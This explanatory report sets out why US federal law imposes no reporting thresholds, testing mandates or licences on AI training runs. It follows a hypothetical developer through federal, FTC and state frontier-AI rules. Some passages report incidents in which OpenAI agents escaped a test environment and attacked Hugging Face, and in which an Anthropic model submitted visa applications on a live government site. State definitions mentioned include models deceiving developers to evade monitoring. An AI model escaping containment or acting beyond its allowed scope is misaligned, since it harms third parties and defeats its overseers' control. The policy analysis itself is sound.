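# Why US federal law has no reporting thresholds, safety testing mandates or licences for AI training runs, and what only Congress can change

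## Training runs, and how a federal duty on a private company comes to exist

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It becomes useful only after a training run, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the parameters to fit. As of early December 2026, no federal statute or rule requires a private company in the United States to report a large training run to the government, test the resulting model before releasing it, or hold a licence to train one.

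Current federal measures on AI are mostly voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described federal policy in July as resting largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with industry and powers that agencies already had. It listed compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider. Congress was still considering legislation in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a leading bill on the most capable models, and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The newest federal step, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), was a meeting on December 3 at which the White House and six companies set target dates under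 an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

In at least one case, the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This requirement applied to one company's model and created no general duty for other developers to report, test or apply for a licence.

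### Reporting, testing and licensing

People who call for "regulating frontier AI" often run these three duties together, though they ask quite different things of a company.

A reporting duty gives the government information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry that would require little beyond reporting. Developers would disclose the amount of computation and data used to train a model, its number of parameters, the sources of its data, the safety tests they ran, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. The government would keep the disclosures confidential, and developers would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The US already requires registration for medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings, and Hadfield finds it striking that no such regime exists specifically for AI. The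 weakness of pure reporting is that the government learns only what the developer already knows. If nobody has checked whether a model helps with making pathogens, the government won't find out from the developer's report.

A testing mandate obliges a company to produce evidence, or to let someone else produce it, by a stated time. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would create such a mandate. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release for a 30-day evaluation, which could be extended by another 30 days.

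Under a licensing requirement, training or releasing a model is unlawful until the government approves it, and a company that goes ahead without approval breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. A regulator deciding whether to license a model's release can look at test results, but one deciding whether to license training would have to judge the size of the planned run, the developer's security and its record, because the model does not exist yet.

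Real proposals mix these types of rule. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, which is close to a licence, except that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. Hadfield's registry also resembles a licence, because commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, and the government could halt the model's use by suspending its registration. A quick way to classify a proposal is by what the company may lawfully do if it files its papers and hears nothing back. It may carry on under a reporting duty, or under a testing mandate once the test is done, but under a licence it must wait.

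### Counting the computation

Any of these duties needs a rule about whom it covers, and lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. The quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, expressed in FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, the number of operations a machine performs each second. A cluster of chips that sustains 4 × 10^19 operations per second would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 of them.

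For the standard type of language model, a short formula gives a good approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

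Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the 10^26 threshold in a short-lived federal reporting rule of 2023.

Meta published the numbers needed to check the formula against a real model. Its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 family reports that the largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations in total. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25. A model of that size would have crossed 10^26 if Meta had trained it on a bit over two and a half times as much text. Llama 3 is old by 2026 standards, but a newer example with equally complete figures is hard to find. As Hadfield points out, governments and the public know little about how these systems are built beyond what the companies choose to disclose.

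Many recent models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those, N in the formula should count only the parameters in use. Developers also spend computation on later rounds of training, and a statute or rule has to specify whether that computation counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches an obligation to running the finished model.

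In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) notes that frontier developers prefer large clusters, which make big training runs easier to detect, but that spreading a run across scattered machines has become more feasible. Rahman therefore recommends registering large clusters as well as regulating models.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, lets the European Commission update the figure without going back through the full Parliament. American legislatures handle fast-changing technical details in much the same way, by delegating them to an agency.

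### From Congress to a duty that a company can breach

Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution gives it. For commercial AI development, the obvious one is the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

A statute can impose a duty by itself, specifying both the threshold and the penalty. More often, Congress outlines the duty and gives an agency authority to fill in the details. Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above a threshold of the department's choosing. Commerce would then have to make a rule under the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It would publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cite the statute that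 authorises it. Anyone could submit written comments. Commerce would have to consider them and publish a final rule explaining its basis and purpose, which would normally take effect no sooner than 30 days later. This is the ordinary route, though the Act has exceptions, including for urgent cases and military or foreign affairs functions.

The rule then needs a means of enforcement. An agency can impose only the penalties that Congress has authorized by statute. Someone also needs the power to demand records from a company that files late or submits meaningless information. A company that objects to the rule can argue in court that Commerce went beyond the statute, skipped a required step or failed to give adequate reasons. If the court agrees, it can set the rule aside.

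The process takes time even after a bill passes. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would direct Commerce to write regulations for covered models, and developers would learn the details of their obligations only when that rulemaking was finished.

### Where an executive order comes in

An executive order is a president's written direction. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives an overarching definition of the term, and that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. Everyone accepts that presidents can issue them, but an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

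A president usually issues an executive order to tell officials how to use power that Congress has already given the executive branch by statute. This is why orders mostly address the government itself. A House committee wrote in 1957 that they are "generally directed to, and govern actions by, Government officials and agencies", and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2010) still treats that as the most widely accepted description.

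The main AI order now in force, Executive Order 14409, gives its commands to named officials. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury Secretary must form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the director of the NSA decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". Several departments must design a framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Developers can decline to take part. The order also disclaims any intention to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and officials must carry it out consistently with applicable law and within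 the money Congress has appropriated.

An executive order can still bind private companies if a statute authorizes it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Richards recounts, Trump used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. He found that meat and poultry met the law's criteria, delegated his powers over the food supply chain to the Secretary of Agriculture, and told the Secretary to take all appropriate action to keep processing plants running. Occasionally the order itself imposes the prohibition. The Conference Board's *types of presidential actions* gives the example of President George H. W. Bush, who banned financial transactions with Iraq in 1990 under an emergency-powers statute that Congress had passed years earlier.

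The 2023 reporting rule worked in the same way. President Biden's order directed Commerce to require reports from developers, but did not itself oblige any developer to file one. Commerce relied on the DPA to require them, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the order was in force. The memorandum surveys eleven groups of existing powers and concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

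A smaller example shows how little an order can change a statute. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its communications where the law permits. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration* tracker, the order preserves the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress wrote into the US Code, and it gives a White House adviser 60 days to propose legislative changes.

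### Undoing an order, a rule and a statute

A president can generally revoke a predecessor's order by signing another. This requires neither public comment nor a vote in Congress. Under a customary procedure that Richards traces to a 1962 order by President Kennedy, the budget office first reviews the draft, then the Attorney General checks its form and legality, and finally the Office of the Federal Register looks for clerical errors. But the 1962 order attaches no consequence to skipping these steps, and presidents have skipped them for significant orders.

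Policies can therefore change back and forth with elections. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one such policy through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to notify their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this with his own order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, and Trump likewise rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, along with many of Biden's other directives.

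A final agency rule is harder to remove than an executive order. Revoking the order that prompted a rule does not by itself end the rule, and to repeal it the agency must ordinarily go through notice and comment again. A statute is harder still to remove because the president cannot revoke it. Repeal requires another statute, passed by both chambers of Congress and either signed by the president or enacted over a veto.

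Congress can also make an existing presidential order more durable by writing its content into law or authorising it after the fact, and in rare cases Congress's inaction may count as approval. Congress never passed such a law for the 2023 reporting requirement, so Trump could withdraw the president's instruction to Commerce without its approval.

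## What federal law requires of an AI developer today

Larkfield is an invented American company that earns more than $500 million a year and is about to train a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the 2023 federal rule. Its own engineers will use the finished model for a few months, mostly to write code and run experiments, before the company sells access to the public. Larkfield has no listed shares and no government contracts. California's law on frontier models covers a company of this size, but most of the federal law that applies to Larkfield also applies to a firm selling accounting software.

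| Stage | What federal law requires | What it leaves to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nothing tied to the model. The data centre may need an air-pollution permit for its generators, and export controls apply if chips go abroad. | Whether to tell the government about the run, write a safety plan or let anyone review it |
| During training | Nothing tied to the amount of computation. Computer-crime law applies if staff use the model to break into other systems. | Whether to report passing 10^26 operations, how well to guard the parameters against theft, and when to stop |
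| Internal use | Ordinary law on employment, privacy and computer crime | Whether to test the model before staff rely on it, and what it may do unsupervised |
| Release | Honest marketing and no unfair practices. Extra rules apply to some uses, such as medical diagnosis. | Whether to test for dangerous capabilities, publish the results or give the government early access |
| After an incident | Truthful answers if an agency investigates. Listed companies, device makers and defense contractors have some duties to report. | Whether to tell any federal agency, if none of those special rules applies |

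Even for the largest companies, pausing the testing or release of a model is voluntary. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argued in a September interview that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can address harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that President Trump created in October. The laws he cites do cover much of what Larkfield might do. But product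 liability is mostly state law and needs an injured person to bring a claim, and whether the federal laws apply mostly depends on what Larkfield has promised, what harm has followed or what the product is for.

### Promises to customers and investors

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. The FTC can therefore bring a case against a developer that falsely advertises that outside experts tested its model for cyber misuse. It may have no deception case against a developer that never mentions testing, unless that silence makes another claim misleading.

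One awkward result is that the FTC has more to enforce against a company with a detailed public safety policy than against one with a vague policy. Voluntary commitments can also give the FTC something to enforce. Under the White House accord of September 29, six companies agreed to internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and to a team that checks those controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A signatory that falsely told its customers it was doing this could face a deception case, although the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to them. Larkfield did not sign the accord and has made no such claim.

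Securities law works in a similar way but protects investors. Even a private company may not mislead the people who buy its shares. A company that lists its shares must also disclose significant risks unprompted. Anthropic applied to go public in late October and warned in its filing that an FTC investigation could bring substantial costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The standard for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. An alarming test result might well meet that standard, but a training run doesn't meet it simply because it is large.

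Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and the information on them, so it would fit poorly if a listed developer's model got out and damaged someone else's servers. The lawsuits that followed might themselves be material, and the developer would then disclose them.

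### Harm to other people

A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. The statute requires that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The words "likely to cause" bring section 5 closest to being a safety law, because they let the FTC act before anyone is injured. The FTC has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) a federal appeals court agreed that unfairness can cover poor data security. By the same reasoning, the FTC might argue that running a badly contained AI agent with internet access is unfair to the people it is likely to injure.

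Even under that argument, Larkfield would not know exactly what the law requires. The standard is reasonableness, and a developer learns what was reasonable from cases against other companies. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different appeals court threw out an order to maintain a "reasonable" security programme because it was too vague to enforce. The injury must also fall on consumers, and it is unclear whether a government department or a large technology company would count as one. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, because civil penalties usually require a breach of an earlier order or of a specific rule.

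FTC settlements come closer to a testing mandate. After a data-security case, the FTC has often required outside assessments every two years for up to 20 years. A similar order could require Larkfield to test its models, but it would bind only Larkfield, and only after a case. The FTC can also undo an order when its priorities change. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The FTC can write industry-wide rules against unfair practices, but it has none on training runs. To write one, it would first have to show that the practice is prevalent and follow a procedure slower than ordinary notice and comment.

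The main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information or cause damage. The Act would cover a Larkfield engineer who directed the model to break into a stranger's server. If the model broke in without being told to, prosecutors would have to find a person who had the necessary intent.

Federal officials describe these incidents differently. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae. He also suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for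 Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions. If Ferguson is right, intent is easier to establish. If the agents acted without instructions, the case for negligence may be strong while the criminal case is weak. Either way, the statute punishes intrusions and lets some victims sue, but does not require anyone to report them.

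The Justice Department may clarify how it would handle such cases. On November 5 it announced its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and develop guidance on prosecutions. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the effect remains to be seen. Companies can learn from prosecution guidance how the department may use existing offences, but only Congress can create a new one.

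### One use or one buyer

Federal law can be demanding once a product has a regulated purpose, such as medical diagnosis. If Larkfield markets its model as a tool for detecting cancer in scans, that intended use makes the model a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Depending on the risk, Larkfield may need evidence that the model works and the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. After that, Larkfield must report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device, usually within 30 days.

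So a single product can be subject to a reporting duty, a testing mandate and something very like a licence. These requirements do not depend on the 3 × 10^26 operations used in training. A much smaller model sold for the same diagnosis would face them too, while Larkfield's model, sold as a general assistant, would face none. The FDA would review the product's safety and effectiveness in diagnosis, not whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

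The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers another narrow area. It was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on August 3. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. The removal duty applies to services that mainly host material from their users, so it would probably cover a public gallery of users' pictures but may not cover a plain chatbot. The duty begins only when a victim complains, long after the model was trained.

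Larkfield would take on further obligations if it sold to the government. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out a Trump order on "woke AI". Agencies that buy large language models must include contract terms requiring "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". They must also obtain basic documents from the seller, including an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its limitations, and guidance for users. For some purchases they can ask for more, such as evaluation results.

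This gives the government leverage, because a seller that knowingly lies to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. But the memorandum is addressed to agencies, and its terms bind Larkfield only when it signs a contract. Larkfield can decline the contract and still train the same model. The neutrality terms cover accuracy and political slant, so a model that is excellent at designing pathogens could satisfy them.

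Defense contracts add a stricter duty to report some cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty covers incidents that affect military information, the contractor systems that hold it, or work the military considers operationally critical. An intrusion by the contractor's model into an unrelated company's systems would not automatically trigger it.

### Could the FTC simply order reports?

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is the strongest counterexample to the claim that federal law has no reporting threshold. It lets the FTC require companies to file "annual or special" reports on their business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the agency can use these orders for broad studies without pursuing a specific enforcement action.

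That language doesn't exclude training runs. The FTC could ask Larkfield how much computation it used to train each model, which dangers it tested for and what it found. It could arguably ask every year. In the 1970s the FTC ordered some 450 large manufacturers to file annual reports on the finances of their lines of business. The companies sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the programme in 1978. In its memorandum, LawAI lists the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing authorities for overseeing frontier models.

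In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study investments between AI developers and cloud companies. It also asked about decisions on new product releases and about governance or oversight rights. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). On October 28, 2026, it sent orders to nine companies in the airline, ride-share, food-delivery and retail industries about the use of personal data to set prices and pay. The companies must answer within 45 days, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

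Larkfield, however, can start its training run tomorrow without filing anything. Section 6(b) lets the FTC order a company to provide information, but the company has no duty to do so until it receives the order. No amount of compute, whether 10^26 operations or any other figure, triggers a duty to report. The FTC must therefore know which companies to ask, and a new developer could finish a large run before the agency thought to send it an order.

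A standing scheme would also run into the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency generally needs public comment and OMB's approval before asking ten or more companies the same questions, which may be why the October orders went to nine. Sending fewer than ten orders to frontier developers would not necessarily avoid the problem, because OMB's regulations presume that questions to all or most of an industry reach ten or more. OMB could still approve the collection. The penalty for ignoring an order is also small for a company of Larkfield's size. The statute sets it at $100 a day, since raised for inflation, though the government can ask a court to compel an answer.

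Even well-designed orders could only obtain information. The FTC could demand the results of safety tests that Larkfield had already run, but section 6(b) does not let it make the company run new ones or hold back a model until the FTC has read the answers. The FTC could arguably build a limited reporting scheme for training runs without a new statute. No such scheme exists, and a later commission could end one as easily as the FTC stopped collecting its reports from manufacturers.

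The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, in an inquiry it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the subject as possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, which section 5 of the FTC Act covers.

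Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. These are compulsory demands for evidence about suspected violations, issued under section 20 of the Act, not section 6(b). Each was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Infobae reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26 and that people at other AI companies received similar demands. As of early November the FTC had brought no case and given no date for the testimony.

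A company that receives an FTC demand risks prosecution if it conceals information the demand covers. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach. The FTC can therefore get a great deal of information from the two developers it is investigating. But it sent its written demands about three months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, to companies whose incidents were already public. If Larkfield had a similar incident that no outsider had noticed, the FTC would have no obvious reason to send it a demand.

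### What OpenAI had to disclose

In July, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment during a test and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

No general federal statute required OpenAI to report the incident to a federal agency, warn Hugging Face or tell the public. The SEC's four-day rule applies to listed companies, and OpenAI had no listed shares. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 calls for reports within 72 hours, but it depends on a rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the duty falls on the organization that suffers the incident. Even with a final rule in force, that would more likely have been Hugging Face, if the rule covered it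 at all. The FTC Act barred OpenAI from deceiving its customers about what had happened. Private contracts may have added duties to particular customers or agencies.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organization GovAI, recounts that OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report under state law. GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent outside investigation, so this gap is not only American. How soon a developer can report an incident also depends on how soon it detects one. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were responsible until four days after the victim went public, so it could not have reported their role sooner. To get an earlier report, a law would have had to make the loss of control itself reportable, or require monitoring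 good enough to notice it.

OpenAI's incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was even further outside federal disclosure law. The main federal health-privacy statute requires American insurers, healthcare providers and their contractors to give notice of data breaches, so it does not cover an Australian government scheme. No general federal statute requires an American developer to tell a foreign government or the State Department about an intrusion by its model. Australian law might impose its own duties. American prosecutors can pursue some intrusions into computers abroad, but that power does not oblige a developer to report itself.

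OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In one case, a practice form failed to load and an Anthropic model instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and the rest in August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on October 8, about five months after the first application.

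The next day, the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement cites no statute, only a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, and does not say what would happen to a company that failed to report. A company that wants the government's goodwill has good reason to comply. But a White House statement is not a law, so an agency trying to punish Larkfield in court for not reporting would need to identify a law that Larkfield had broken.

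Later events fit that reading. Within days the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. NIST, the NSA and CISA then published their key practices, which are expressly voluntary and include notifying the government. On October 17 Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. On November 12 Michael briefed the task force on his progress towards national standards for reporting, and its members discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA noted that the 2015 law protecting companies that voluntarily share cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

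## State frontier AI laws and the attempts to displace them

Federal law lets Larkfield decide whether to write a safety plan, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers such as Larkfield to publish one and follow it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The White House and some members of Congress have spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so.

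### Who the laws cover and what they require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations meets the definition if its developer adds another 2 × 10^25 afterwards. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties fall on this group. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

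New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban and uses California's definitions almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

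Illinois copied most of the same text and added to it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires an independent audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
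| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

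In the safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects the model's parameters from theft and manages models that only its own staff use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only a few listed model behaviours, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control.

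Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A heavily funded start-up with no sales would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released, but if it did neither, the main penalty clause in each of the three laws would not apply to it.

### Larkfield from December 2026 to 2028

Suppose Larkfield has offices in all three states and starts its run on December 15, 2026, on a cluster that performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The run passes 10^26 operations in mid-January and reaches 3 × 10^26 in mid-March. Larkfield's engineers use the model over the summer, and the company releases it to the public in September 2027.

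In December 2026, only California's law applies. Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training, and SB 53 gives newcomers no grace period, so it must have published a framework by then. It must also give the staff who handle these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and it may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger. It must report critical safety incidents, although on a literal reading the model is not a frontier model until the run passes 10^26 operations in January. Larkfield does not have to tell California that the run has begun or how large it is.

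From January 1, 2027, Larkfield must have disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois and pay a share of each state's cost of running its law. Its framework must now meet New York's requirements too, and the 72-hour deadline applies in both New York and Illinois. While its engineers are using the model, Larkfield must send all three states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. When it releases the model in September, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. One document can serve all three states, though the summaries must be machine-readable for Illinois.

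In **2028**, Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin. Larkfield must hire an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires a report on whether Larkfield substantially complied. Larkfield then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

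California has passed laws on AI audits but does not require frontier developers to have them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must write criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that no developer has to hire one. However, an audit that follows the state's standards would be relevant evidence if somebody later sued over harm from the model, which gives Larkfield a reason to consider one. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state before they offer or carry out certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

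### Do any of these laws require a licence or a particular test?

None of these laws requires a licence for a training run. In New York and Illinois, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and some contacts. This is a reporting duty. Neither state has to approve the statement, and neither law gives officials a ground for refusing a complete one, so Larkfield can file and carry on without waiting for a reply. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. For a full year of training without a statement, Larkfield would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue.

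The laws require Larkfield to evaluate its model in some way, because it must follow a framework that covers how it assesses dangerous capabilities. They do not prescribe a particular test or a result the model must achieve. Larkfield could pay biologists to spend two months trying to extract instructions for making a pathogen, or run an automated quiz over a weekend. Either might comply if the framework described it honestly. But if Larkfield commits to the two months in its framework, skipping them is a violation, so being specific increases its legal risk. New York slightly offsets this incentive to be vague by requiring Larkfield to describe its methods "in detail".

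Illinois's auditors will check whether Larkfield followed the rules and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Even if the biologists did extract the instructions, none of the three statutes would let a state official block the release.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company knowingly released an unsafe product. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, the state's attorney general asked in September for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails. If a court granted it, the injunction would restrict development more directly than any of the three frontier laws, although it would bind only OpenAI.

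The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control or theft of a model's parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage alone would generally have to exceed $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. These limits help explain why California officials considered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident below the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadline probably would not have led to a report either.

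### What it takes to displace a state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but it does not mention executive orders. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by listing what states may no longer regulate. Courts also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for the states.

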